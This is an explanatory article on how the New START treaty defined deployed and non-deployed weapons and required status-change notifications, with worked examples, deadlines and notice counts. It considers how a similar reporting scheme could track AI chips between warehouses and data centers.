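# New START status-change notifications as a model for reporting AI chip movements

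## What New START limited, and why its notices are compared with AI chips

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that governed their long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026. When either country took a missile out of its silo for repair, or put one back, it had to tell the other, usually within five days, and identify the missile. Such a message, called a status-change notice, reports that a specific item has moved to another declared category or another place.

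The same kind of notice could in principle cover AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. If 20,000 of them left a warehouse for a data center today, a foreign government would have to infer the move from satellite pictures, purchase records or intelligence. Under a notice rule, it would be told within days and given an identifier for every chip. The comparison is tempting because an owner of either missiles or chips can keep a large stock just out of use, where a limit on those in use does not apply, and bring it back later. New START's negotiators addressed this problem, but unevenly.

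### The treaty's dates and its three limits

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Article XIV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* set a term of ten years and allowed an extension of no more than five. The two governments agreed to extend it by the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for one more year, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

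New START limited three kinds of weapons: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), launched from silos or heavy vehicles; submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs); and heavy bombers equipped for nuclear arms. In the treaty, "launcher" means the silo, vehicle or submarine tube, not the missile inside it.

Each side had seven years, until 5 February 2018, to meet three limits, and both did. The table compares those limits with the two countries' holdings on 1 September 2014, about halfway through that period, as listed in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*.

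| What counted | Ceiling | United States, 2014 | Russia, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and deployed heavy bombers | 700 | 794 | 528 |
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber | 1,550 | 1,642 | 1,643 |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed | 800 | 912 | 911 |

New START counted the warheads actually on each missile but counted every bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. The negotiators chose this rule because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

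### Why an empty launcher counted

In July 2009 the two presidents agreed to limits only on delivery vehicles and warheads. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the treaty, the parties added the third ceiling, on deployed and non-deployed launchers, as the talks went on.

The 800 limit also covered launchers held in reserve. With a few exceptions, a launcher counted as deployed only while it held a missile. A government could therefore get under the ceiling of 700 by removing missiles and leaving the silos in working order, then go back over it by putting the missiles back. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a paper from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, says the 800 limit was meant to constrain the launchers and bombers available for deployment, making it harder to "break out" of the treaty.

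In 2014, Russia had 528 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the limit of 700. It also had 383 launchers and bombers that were not deployed, which put its total 111 over the third limit of 800. Without that limit, Russia could lawfully have kept all 383. The United States had a smaller reserve of 118. Not all of either country's reserve was necessarily ready to return to service, because a launcher counted until its owner had converted or destroyed it, and some may have been derelict.

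Most changes between the two categories were routine. The State Department expected up to two American Trident submarines to be in long overhaul at any time. When one went into the yard, its missiles came out and no longer counted toward the limit of 700, but its empty tubes still counted toward the limit of 800. The same thing happened on a smaller scale whenever a silo needed maintenance. Each side needed to know which of the other's launchers were empty and when that changed, because an empty launcher alone was not a sign of cheating.

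The treaty was looser about the rest of the reserve than about launchers. It did not limit the number of spare missiles, but each side had to keep them at listed kinds of facility, mark each with a unique identifier (usually the factory serial number), and report their movements. According to the Arms Control Association, this seemed enough because spare missiles matter less when launchers are limited and systems for rapidly reloading them are banned. The treaty neither limited nor tracked spare warheads, including those removed from deployed missiles.

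That last omission was large. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded every delivery system with as many warheads as it can carry, though it thinks a full upload is highly unlikely. It also estimates that crews could load bombers with weapons stored at their own bases within days or weeks, while refilling the 50 empty silos that the United States keeps "warm" would probably take several years. A reserve is more worrying the larger it is and the faster it can return to use, and AI chips can return to use quickly.

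### Chips, servers, racks and clusters

An AI chip is one packaged accelerator, such as the Nvidia H100, that performs very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A chip cannot work on its own, so manufacturers mount several, commonly eight, in a server, which is a computer in a flat metal case with its own memory, network connections and ordinary processors. A rack is a steel cabinet that holds servers and supplies them with power and, in newer designs, liquid cooling. A cluster is a group of racks joined by a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one job, such as training a single large model. A data center is a building that houses one or more clusters.

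The 20,000 chips in the example would fill 2,500 eight-chip servers, or 625 racks at four servers to a rack. Nvidia's denser systems put 72 chips in a rack, so the same chips would fill about 280 racks. Trucks normally carry servers or whole racks, and seldom loose chips, so a single delivery can change the status of hundreds of chips.

If two governments agreed to run no more than 100,000 AI chips each, one of them could comply while having 100,000 installed, meaning mounted in live clusters, and another 60,000 in a warehouse. If it also had a data center with spare power, cooling and rack space, its technicians could connect the stored chips within weeks and raise its computing capacity by 60 percent. A cap on deployed missiles alone would have left the same loophole, though refilling a silo takes longer than connecting stored chips.

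New START offers three precedents for dealing with stored chips. A treaty could cap installed and stored chips together, as the 800 limit did for launchers. It could track each stored chip without capping the number, as New START did with spare missiles, or it could ignore stored chips, as New START did with spare warheads. The missile precedent fits the hardware best, because a stored chip needs a powered and cooled rack slot before it can be used, just as a stored missile needs a launcher. If slots are scarce and slow to build, governments could limit the slots and only track the chips.

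The comparison is loose, however, because a missile silo has one purpose, while an empty rack may be meant for ordinary web servers. Any growing cloud company has many empty racks. A ban on rapid reloading would also be impractical in a data center, where staff routinely replace failed servers. An agreement that relied on scarce slots would therefore depend more than New START did on its record of where the chips are, and so on prompt notices.

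Two further differences affect how useful a notice would be. A missile in its silo affects the balance of forces only by being there, so removing it restores the earlier balance. But in five days, 20,000 installed chips deliver 2.4 million chip-hours of computation, and switching them off afterwards does not undo the training they have done. Chips are also often used by someone other than their owner. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Even an accurate notice of a chip's location would not show who is using it.

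Stored chips lose value as newer models overtake them, so governments have less reason to stockpile them for years than to stockpile missiles. This does little to deter a government that wants a surge in computing power within the next few months.

### Data exchange, notice and inspection

New START used three separate tools to keep its counts accurate, and a proposal for chips could adopt one without the others.

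In a data exchange, the two governments gave each other a full inventory of the numbers, types and locations of everything the treaty limited, as of one date. They made the first exchange within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force and updated it every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). A status-change notice updated the inventory between exchanges, usually for a single item. The owner supplied the information in both, and in inspections officials from the other country visited sites to compare what was there with what the owner had declared. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, and eight at places such as storage, repair and formerly declared facilities.

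If a crew removed an American missile from its silo for repair in April, the inventory of 1 March would still list it there, by identifier. Without a notice, the Russian copy would be wrong until September, and a satellite image of the missile on the road would be alarming and hard to interpret. With a notice, the record would show the missile at a repair facility and the silo as empty, and an inspector who arrived in June would know what to expect.

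The notice also made it easier to catch its sender in a violation. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that a country would break the treaty if one of its spare missiles turned up at an unlisted facility, or anywhere other than its location in the database. Because the owner had declared a location for every missile, a single missile seen elsewhere could be evidence of a violation. A six-monthly total would not have allowed this check, since one unexplained missile is compatible with almost any total.

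For chips, the inventory would be a register of each chip's identifier, type, location and status, which notices would then keep current. New START's inventory was easier to set up because both countries had already spent years declaring missiles to each other under the 1991 START treaty. A new missile came under New START when it first left the factory, and governments could copy that rule because only a small number of plants make advanced AI chips. But companies have already sold millions of chips into many countries, often through resellers, and no state holds a complete list of them. Notices about changes would be of limited use until such a list existed.

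### No agreement covers chips yet

As of late November 2026, no published agreement between states requires them to notify each other when AI chips move or change status. Some governments collect information on chips, but from their own companies and exporters rather than from rival states.

The closest diplomatic activity is between Washington and Beijing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September on a new forum that was to meet by November; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reproduces passages from both announcements, which describe the forum as a place to exchange views on risks and benefits and don't mention chips. The channel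 is so far for emergencies, but it could one day carry routine notices, as the US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers did for New START.

In November Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The US limits chip sales to China unilaterally, and Bessent spoke of tightening those limits. They don't commit the US to share information with China, and they give China little reason to share its own.

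Nothing has replaced the nuclear notices either. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November that promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and they announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

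## How the treaty decided whether a launcher was deployed

The notices reported changes of status, so the two governments first had to agree on what the statuses were. They did so in Part One of the Protocol, which lists 90 definitions with the same legal force as the treaty's main text. A silo counted as deployed if it held a missile and its owner had not set it aside for testing, training or space launches, whether or not the missile worked.

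### Launchers, missiles and bombers

Test launchers, training launchers and launchers at space launch facilities were non-deployed even with a missile inside. Once the shipyard had launched a submarine, each of its launch tubes was deployed if it held an SLBM and was not meant for testing or training. A missile was deployed if it sat in a deployed launcher and non-deployed anywhere else, so a missile in a test silo was non-deployed until its launch. Under these definitions each side always had as many deployed missiles as deployed launchers, which gave the other side an easy check on its figures.

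Test and training silos counted toward the limit of 800 but not the limit of 700, so an owner might have been tempted to relabel working silos as test or training silos. Article IV, in the treaty text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, tightly restricted this by allowing test launchers only at test ranges and only one training silo at a silo base for each type of missile assigned there.

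A few launchers fell outside both categories. A "soft-site" launcher was any fixed launcher on land other than a silo, and it did not count toward the limit of 800. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a US government commentary written for the Senate, notes that all the launchers at US space launch facilities were soft-site launchers. The United States also had four training silos at its missile bases and three engineering models of silos in Utah. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, had counted all seven, but New START did not count them because they were neither intended nor used to launch anything.

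Bombers normally carried no nuclear weapons, so the treaty used a different rule for them. A heavy bomber equipped for nuclear arms counted as deployed unless it was a test aircraft or was at a repair or production facility. Each side could have no more than ten test bombers, because inspectors had no right to examine them.

### Repair and storage were places

A missile's status depended on whether it was in a launcher, and the database recorded its location separately. An owner could not declare a missile "under repair" or "in storage". A repair facility was a site outside a missile or submarine base that the owner had listed for repairing or maintaining missiles, and a storage facility was also a listed site.

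A faulty missile counted as deployed as long as it stayed in its silo, however serious the fault. When the crew lifted it out, the missile and the silo both became non-deployed. If the missile then went to the base's maintenance facility, a repair facility elsewhere, a storage depot and finally another silo, it moved four times but changed status only twice, when it left the first silo and when it entered the second.

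A bomber's status depended on its location. A bomber overhauled in a hangar at its own air base stayed deployed, while the same work at a listed repair facility, which by definition was outside an air base, made it non-deployed. Putting a bomber in storage did not change its status, because only repair and production facilities had that effect. Even old American bombers awaiting elimination at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona counted as deployed until crews had cut them up.

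The database listed each Davis-Monthan bomber as "based" at the air base that normally supported it and "located" at Davis-Monthan, and only the first entry counted toward the limits. Each government also listed submarines in overhaul at their home base, because neither wanted inspectors near the sensitive equipment in the shipyard where the submarines actually were. The negotiators accepted this because satellites could generally keep track of submarines.

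The owner had to declare any site that met the definition of a production facility, but it could choose which sites to list as repair, storage or training facilities. The two governments therefore did not have to declare every workshop capable of fixing a missile. The treaty barred weapons from unlisted sites, so this choice did not create places to hide them. The same approach would suit servers, which technicians can repair in almost any workshop.

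### Permitted places and time in transit

The treaty allowed non-deployed missiles and non-deployed ICBM launchers at factories, loading sites, repair and storage facilities, conversion or elimination facilities, test ranges and space launch facilities. Non-deployed missiles could also be at submarine bases and at the maintenance facilities of missile bases. They could not be in the silo fields, so a crew could not keep a spare missile beside an empty silo. An empty ICBM launcher could also be anywhere on a missile base, or at a training facility.

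"Transit" meant the one-way movement of a non-deployed missile or non-deployed mobile launcher from one facility to another. Article IV limited each transit to 30 days. Without that limit, an owner could have kept missiles in transit indefinitely, away from any site that inspectors could visit. Article IV did not limit how long a missile could stay at a repair or storage facility, so a missile could remain "in repair" for years as long as it was at the location listed in the database.

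Under the treaty, a mobile launcher on patrol with its missile counted as deployed, not in transit. It had to be based at a missile base, but it could travel freely because the two governments thought missiles dispersed in the field would be more likely to survive an attack and would therefore make a first strike less attractive.

### START I counted empty launchers as full

START I's negotiators had avoided most of this bookkeeping. Under Article III of START I, each deployed launcher "shall be considered to contain" one deployed missile. If a crew removed an ICBM from its silo without replacing it, the missile still counted as being in the silo while it stayed at that base. A missile removed from a submarine also still counted as being in its tube, as long as it was at, or on its way to, a site where spare missiles were allowed.

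This produced some strange entries. After the United States retired its Peacekeeper ICBM, the empty silos still counted as deployed, according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. So did 96 tubes on four submarines that the Navy had converted to other uses, although the tubes could no longer hold a ballistic missile. Of two identical missiles in the same storage bunker, one might count as deployed and the other not, depending on how many tubes the submarine fleet had.

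The advantage of START I's counting rule was that routine maintenance hardly ever changed the total. If crews serviced 50 silos in a year, removing and returning each missile once, the number of deployed missiles under START I did not change. Under New START, the same work caused 100 status changes, each covering a missile and its silo. When a submarine with 24 tubes went into overhaul, 24 missiles and 24 tubes became non-deployed, and all of them became deployed again when the submarine returned to service.

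The Bureau presented the extra notices as a gain. Each removal or installation would produce one, and together with the identifiers they would show each country how the other operated and maintained its missiles. That is a fair claim, but START I's rule kept an owner from lowering the count by emptying silos, so the owner had nothing to gain from taking missiles out and keeping them nearby. New START's count was more accurate on any given day, but it needed constant correction and went out of date once either side stopped sending notices.

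Governments would face the same choice with AI chips. If they counted every slot built for an AI chip as full, operators could replace failed servers all year without telling anyone. But the count would be too high wherever a data center had empty slots, and it would not show where the chips were. To learn that, governments would need a rule like New START's and have to accept the notices that came with it.

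New START kept the old rule only for missiles that travel and launch from a sealed tube, or canister. Each canister counted as containing a missile from the day it first left the factory that loaded it until the missile had flown or the owner had removed it for elimination. This rule makes sense where outsiders cannot easily look inside a container, as with a closed server.

### When a new weapon began to count

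New START began to cover a new weapon at a moment that outsiders had some chance of seeing. It covered missiles and mobile launchers from when they first left the factory, and bombers from when the finished airframe first left the assembly building. It covered a submarine's missile tubes from when the submarine was launched, and a silo once its door was installed and closed.

START I began counting silos earlier than New START did, when builders finished digging and poured the concrete, or 12 months after digging began if that came first. From then on, the silo also counted as holding a missile. Under New START, a finished silo was a non-deployed launcher until a crew loaded a missile into it.

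When a missile was transported in separate stages, the first stage alone counted as the missile. This rule covered every American type. A new type of missile was a prototype until its owner had launched more than 20 missiles of that type or deployed a launcher for them. Prototypes were non-deployed, so they did not count toward any limit, but they needed identifiers and notifications like other missiles.

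### How an item left the count

A retired weapon still counted until its owner had converted or eliminated it under the Protocol. The Congressional Research Service called the Protocol's procedures for doing so "far less demanding" than START I's.

The owner first gave notice that the work was starting and of the procedure it would use. It then did the work, either at a listed facility or where the weapon stood, and sent a second notice when it finished. It had to leave the result where the other side could check it by satellite, inspection or both. It could reuse what was left only after this step, and only for purposes consistent with the treaty.

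The table gives the main procedures and viewing periods. A dash means that the procedure relied on the other method alone.

| Item | What the owner did | Visible to satellites | Open to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-fueled missile, eliminated | Burned or washed out the first stage's propellant, then holed, cut or crushed the empty case | 60 days, or 30 for cases collected in a batch | 30 days |
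| Silo, eliminated | Used one of two listed methods or one of its own | During the work and for 60 days after | 30 days |
| Mobile launcher, eliminated | Followed every step of a fixed procedure | 60 days, or 30 for a batch; less if an inspection came first | 30 days |
| Submarine tube, eliminated | Followed a fixed procedure | 60 days | – |
| Submarine tube, converted | Made it unable to launch a ballistic missile | – | 30 days, at a submarine base |
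| Bomber, eliminated | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two | 60 days | – |
| Bomber, converted | Made it unable to use nuclear arms | – | 30 days, grounded at a viewing site |

Satellites could confirm that an owner had cut a bomber in two, but inspectors generally had to visit to confirm that it had altered a bomb bay or launch tube. Two rules made destruction harder to reverse. The owner had to cut a bomber somewhere that was obviously not an assembly joint, and it could not level the ground over a destroyed silo until the 60 days had passed or an inspection had taken place. An owner that blew up a missile's first stage only had to report it, because no intact case was left to display.

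The *Analysis* also explains that an eliminated submarine tube stopped counting toward the total as soon as the owner finished the work and sent the notice. The other side's 60-day viewing period therefore began after the total had fallen.

The owner had more discretion over conversions. It could devise its own method for converting submarine tubes or bombers, but it had to exhibit the first converted item of each type. If the other government had doubts about a new method, it could ask for a discussion and demonstration in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled questions about the treaty. The owner could keep using the method in the meantime. Russia later disputed some American conversions.

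Some weapons left the count without any of these procedures. A missile stopped counting when its owner launched it or fired its first stage on a test stand. A weapon counted as eliminated if it was lost in an accident or damaged beyond repair, even if recovery or repair was possible but too expensive to be practical. A museum piece or ground trainer left the count only after its owner had made it inoperable. After an owner removed everything covered by the treaty from a site, the site stayed in the database as a formerly declared facility, and inspectors could still visit to check whether it was back in use.

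Leaving aside soft-site launchers and bombers without nuclear equipment, the rules came down to these facts and events:

| Status | Deciding fact | Events that changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed launcher | Held a missile and was not for testing, training or space launches | Crew removed or launched the missile |
| Non-deployed launcher | Was empty, or was for testing, training or space launches | Crew loaded a missile into an ordinary launcher; owner converted or eliminated the launcher |
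| Deployed missile | Was in a deployed launcher | Crew removed or launched it |
| Non-deployed missile | Had left the factory and was not in a deployed launcher | Crew loaded it into an ordinary launcher; owner launched, test-fired or eliminated it |
| Missile or mobile launcher in transit | Was non-deployed and moving between two facilities | Arrived, within 30 days |
| Deployed bomber | Had nuclear equipment, was not a test aircraft and was not at a repair or production facility | Arrived at a repair or production facility; owner converted or eliminated it |
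| Non-deployed bomber | Was a test aircraft, or was at a repair or production facility | Left the repair or production facility; owner converted or eliminated it |
| No longer counted | Owner had converted or eliminated it, or it was lost or beyond repair | – |

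## What had to be notified, when, and in what form

Part Four of the Protocol listed the events that each government had to report to the other and set deadlines for reporting them. An Annex on Notifications, which the Department of Defense has put online, supplied the forms, numbered from Format 2 to Format 43. Many of these concerned running the treaty, such as flight plans for inspectors' aircraft and requests for meetings. Format 3 covered any inventory change without its own form, including a missile's move between deployed and non-deployed status. The State Department (2023) wrote that most notices were mainly meant to help each side check the other's compliance, especially in combination with inspections.

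### The deadlines

The table gives the main deadlines. A dash means that the Annex had no numbered format for that notice.

| Event | Deadline | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory at the start of the treaty | Within 45 days of entry into force | – |
| Full update of the inventory | Within 30 days of the end of each six-month period | 2 |
| Any change in the inventory without its own form, such as a missile leaving its silo | Within 5 days after | 3 |
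| Solid-fueled missile leaves the factory | At least 48 hours before | 9 |
| ICBM travels to or from a test range abroad | Within 5 days after | 10 |
| One major bomber exercise a year | 14 days before it starts, and within 48 hours after it ends | 13, 14 |
| Yearly plan for conversions and eliminations | Within 20 days of the new year | 24 |
| Intention to convert or eliminate an item | At least 30 days before work starts | 21 |
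| Start of that work | Within 5 days after | 22 |
| Completion of that work | Within 5 days after | 23 |
| First list of inspectors | Within 25 days of entry into force | 29 |
| Arrival of an inspection team | At least 32 hours before | 33 |
| Inspectors' choice of site | Usually within 4 hours of their arrival | – |
| Reply to a request for a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission | Within 15 days | 39 |
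| Complaint about poor recordings of flight-test data | Within 180 days of receiving them | 16 |
| Explanation of the poor recordings | Within 60 days of the complaint | 17 |

Because New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, the first inventories were due by 22 March. The six-month periods began on 1 March and 1 September, so each update described the forces as of one of those dates and was due around the end of that month.

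Owners reported most changes to their weapons after the event, within five days. This limit came from START I, whose notification protocol, in the copy published by FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), set the same deadline for changes in the data. The limit applied to each event separately. If a crew took a missile out of its silo on Monday and put it back on Wednesday, the owner had to report both changes, even though the inventory was the same on Thursday as on Sunday.

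Solid-fueled ICBMs and SLBMs leaving a factory were an exception to the ordinary five-day rule. The Protocol required the owner to give notice at least 48 hours before the departure so that the other side could use its satellites to confirm it. Liquid-fueled missiles and mobile launchers came under the five-day rule. Some summaries misstate the 48-hour rule, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, which says that the parties must give notice "within 48 hours of any treaty-limited item leaving" a production facility. That wording would cover every kind of weapon and would allow an owner to report two days after the departure, when the missile might already be in a bunker.

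Conversion and elimination required the most paperwork. The yearly plan gave only the types and numbers of weapons the owner expected to convert or destroy. The notice of intention, due at least 30 days before the work began, added the identifiers, location and planned start date. The owner could put several items in one message but had to report the intention, start and completion for each.

The owner of a new type of missile had to declare the type after its twentieth flight test, or 30 days before deploying it if that came sooner. The two governments also gave advance notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement, and of one large bomber exercise a year under a 1989 agreement. New START incorporated both duties, and they applied them provisionally from the day they signed the treaty.

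Two other forms covered situations that also arise with AI chips. Format 7 covered transfers of missiles to or from a third country, which in practice meant the long-standing American arrangement with the United Kingdom. The notification gave the missiles' identifiers and the date and place of the transfer. Format 11 covered any visit by a heavy bomber that lasted more than 24 hours. If the bomber was in its owner's country, the owner had to name the place. If it was abroad, the owner only had to name one of ten regions, such as Northern Europe or East Asia, and didn't have to disclose the airfield.

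### Format 3, field by field

Format 3 was a short form. The table shows its fields, with an invented example in which a Russian crew lowers a missile into a silo.

| Field | What the sender entered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Sender, year, serial number and format number | RNC/SOA 14-0412/3 |
| References | Headers of earlier notices about connected events | RNC/SOA 14-0398/3 |
| Item | Type and category, with any variant or version | ICBM of a given type |
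| Place of change | Name and coordinates, plus the submarine's name or the launcher's designation and coordinates where these applied | The base and silo 17 |
| Unique identifiers | Separate lists for deployed and non-deployed items | One number, under "deployed" |
| Number of items | Increase or decrease, and the total after the change | +001, total 046 |
| Facility changed | Name and coordinates, where applicable | Blank |
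| Date of change | Day, month and year | 10 June 2014 |
| Remarks | Reason for the change, if necessary | Blank |

The header in the example shows that this was the 412th notice Russia sent in 2014 and that it used Format 3. All New START notices carried the prefix "SOA". The reference points to an earlier notice, which reported the missile's arrival at the base. The Annex required a reference whenever a change followed from an event the sender had already reported, so the receiving government could trace a missile's history back through earlier notices.

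Each entry consisted of the fields from the item to the date of change, and a message could contain several entries. Loading a missile into a silo required more than one entry, because the silo and the missile became deployed at the same moment. Silos had no unique identifiers, so the owner identified them by designation and coordinates, which were enough because silos could not move.

The form required both the change and the new total. If a base went from 45 deployed missiles to 46, the receiving office could check the new total against its own record as soon as the message arrived. If that record showed 44 missiles before the change, one side had made a mistake or a notice was missing.

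A government that removed a missile had to report which missile it was and when and where it had removed it, but it did not have to say whether the missile was faulty or due for inspection, or whether another had replaced it. The other government could guess the reason from the missile's next destination.

Serial numbers ran from 01 to 9999 and started again each year, so neither side could send more than 9,999 notices in a calendar year without changing the form. Each entry could cover at most 999 items. Neither limit was likely to be a problem for two countries with roughly a thousand launchers and bombers each. Under the same limit on items, the 20,000 AI chips that moved from a warehouse to a data center in the opening example would need 21 entries for the departure and 21 for the arrival. All 42 could fit in one message, but the sender would also have to list the identifier of every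 chip.

### Warhead numbers changed only twice a year

Each party declared its warhead numbers in the six-monthly update, not under the five-day rule. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the update gave the total that counted toward the limit of 1,550, the totals on ICBMs and on SLBMs, and the number at each missile or submarine base. Inspectors learned the number on each missile only when they visited a base, where the hosts declared it for every deployed missile.

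If a crew added two warheads to a missile in its silo in April, the other government would not see the change in the figures until September, and even then only as part of the total for the base. Notices that a missile had become non-deployed helped somewhat, because its warheads stopped counting at the same time. The State Department said such notices could reveal both small and large changes in Russia's warhead numbers, for example when a submarine went into long-term maintenance and its missiles were removed.

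Format 3 had no field for warheads. If a base had declared 120 warheads on 50 missiles, the average was 2.4 per missile, but the missile that had just left might have carried one warhead or several. The receiving government could update its count of deployed missiles exactly but had to estimate the change in the warhead count until the next six-monthly figures arrived.

### One missile and its silo

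The history below is invented, but the notices follow the Annex and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The history begins with a new solid-fueled ICBM at a factory in Russia. The third column gives the latest date on which Russia could send each notice.

| Date | Event | Notice | Change in the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2014 | Missile leaves the factory | Format 9, by 8 March | One more non-deployed missile |
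| 14 March 2014 | Missile reaches a storage facility | Format 3, by 19 March | Storage facility gains a missile |
| 2 June 2014 | Missile leaves storage and reaches a base's maintenance facility two days later | Format 3, by 7 June | Storage facility loses a missile, base gains one |
| 10 June 2014 | Crew loads the missile into a silo | Format 3, by 15 June | Missile and silo become deployed |
| 14 April 2015 | Crew removes the missile because of a fault | Format 3, by 19 April | Missile and silo become non-deployed |
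| 20 April 2015 | Missile leaves the base and reaches a repair facility three days later | Format 3, by 25 April | Base loses a missile, repair facility gains one |
| January 2016 | Russia plans to convert a silo | Format 24, by 20 January | None |
| March 2016 | Russia names the silo it intends to convert | Format 21, by 2 March | None |
| 1 April 2016 | Conversion starts | Format 22, by 6 April | None |
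| 20 May 2016 | Conversion is complete | Format 23, by 25 May | Silo stops counting |
| 5 September 2016 | Missile leaves the repair facility and reaches a test range three days later | Format 3, by 10 September | Repair facility loses a missile, test range gains one |
| 5 October 2016 | Russia launches the missile in a test | Format 15, in advance, and Format 3, by 10 October | Missile stops counting |

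Russia sends 13 messages about one missile and one silo in 31 months. The number could be higher, because the table assumes that whenever the missile moves between sites, Russia reports its departure and arrival together. Three of those journeys take two or three days, so a single Format 3 with two entries can meet both deadlines. A journey of two weeks would need separate notices.

Only four of the twelve rows record a missile or silo changing between deployed and non-deployed or leaving the count. Most of the others record movements, plans or the start of work. The missile spends more than 16 months at the repair facility, but Russia doesn't have to send any notifications during that time because neither the missile's status nor its location changes.

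The silo counts toward the limit of 800 until Russia has completed the conversion and sent Format 23. That notice updates the inventory, so Russia doesn't also send a Format 3. After launching or test-firing a missile, the owner sends a Format 3 instead of the three notices for elimination. A launch also requires the advance notice. Launching and test-firing were common ways to dispose of missiles. The State Department's report lists 14 missiles that the United States removed from the count in 2024, of which it launched three, test-fired six, and eliminated five under the treaty's procedures. By then neither country was sending the notices that would have reported these removals.

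The six-monthly inventories would have shown much less of this history. They would have placed the missile in its silo in September 2014 and March 2015, and at the repair facility in September 2015, March 2016 and September 2016. They would have missed its stay at the storage facility, because the missile arrived after 1 March 2014 and left before 1 September. The other government could learn of that stay only from the notices, and could then decide whether to send inspectors there.

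### The channel and corrections

Each government sent and received notices through its own Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The two centers also exchanged the six-monthly updates, and they used Greenwich Mean Time so that deadlines fell at the same moment in Washington and Moscow.

A few messages did not go through the centers. The leader of an inspection team named the site to be inspected by handing the escort a form after arriving in the country. A government that changed a facility's diagram announced the change through the centers but had up to 72 hours to deliver the new diagram through diplomatic channels. It also used diplomatic channels when it wanted to exempt a facility from inspection temporarily.

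The numbering made it possible to notice a lost message. If the American center received notices 0411 and 0413 from Moscow but not 0412, it would know one was missing before comparing any missile counts. The references and running totals in the notices gave two further checks.

If a notice was unclear, the receiving government had to use Format 41 to identify the doubtful parts and ask for an explanation. The sender used Format 42 to clarify, correct or modify the original. For example, if a clerk typed the identifier of a missile that was already in another silo, the receiving center would find the same missile in two places and could ask which entry was right. The sender could also correct its own mistake without waiting for a question. The *Analysis* gives no deadline for replying to a Format 41, although it gives one for explaining poor flight-test recordings.

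The negotiators also provided for messages they had not foreseen. A government whose information did not fit a standard form could send Format 43, a blank message on any subject connected with the treaty, or raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

### Keeping the inventory current

Every six months, an update replaced all the figures in the database created by the initial exchange. The *Analysis* says that a notice had to contain enough information for the receiving side to make all the necessary changes to the database between updates.

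For example, the update for 1 March might show 50 deployed missiles at one base. During the next six months the owner reports that it has removed three missiles and installed two, so the receiving side's record for 1 September should show 49. If the owner's new update shows 50, a notice is missing or one of the entries is wrong, and the two sides can use the identifiers to find the missile that doesn't match.

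Updates arrived some weeks after the date they described. If the figures for 1 September came on 28 September, the receiving side had to add the changes that the owner had reported during September to bring the record up to date. Notices could also come up to five days after the events they reported, so for everything except warheads the database was normally no more than five days out of date, provided that the owner was honest and punctual.

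Without the notices, the database could have been almost seven months out of date. A change on 2 March would have first appeared in the September update, which the owner could send as late as 30 September.

### How many notices there were

By 1 February 2023 the two governments had exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to State Department figures in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law. Russia stopped sending them on 28 February 2023 and the United States on 1 June.

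The treaty had been in force for almost exactly 12 years on the date of that total, so the two countries together sent an average of about 2,121 notices a year (25,449 ÷ 12), or about six a day. If each sent half, each used about 1,060 of its 9,999 serial numbers a year.

The rate per item depends on which items one counts. The same article lists 800 launchers and bombers for the United States in March 2023 and 759 for Russia in September 2022, a total of 1,559. Dividing 2,121 by 1,559 gives 1.36 notices per launcher or bomber per year, or about one every nine months. A State Department presentation from 2012 lists 1,040 and 881 respectively, a total of 1,921, which lowers the rate to 1.10.

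Both calculations leave out the missiles, although notices tracked each of them too. The two countries had 1,202 deployed missiles and bombers at the later dates. Adding these to the 1,559 launchers and bombers gives 2,761 items, with the bombers counted twice, and a rate of about 0.8 notices per item per year. Counting spare missiles would lower the rate further. An agreement on chips would track them individually, so the rate that includes missiles is the closer comparison. It suggests somewhat less than one notice per item per year.

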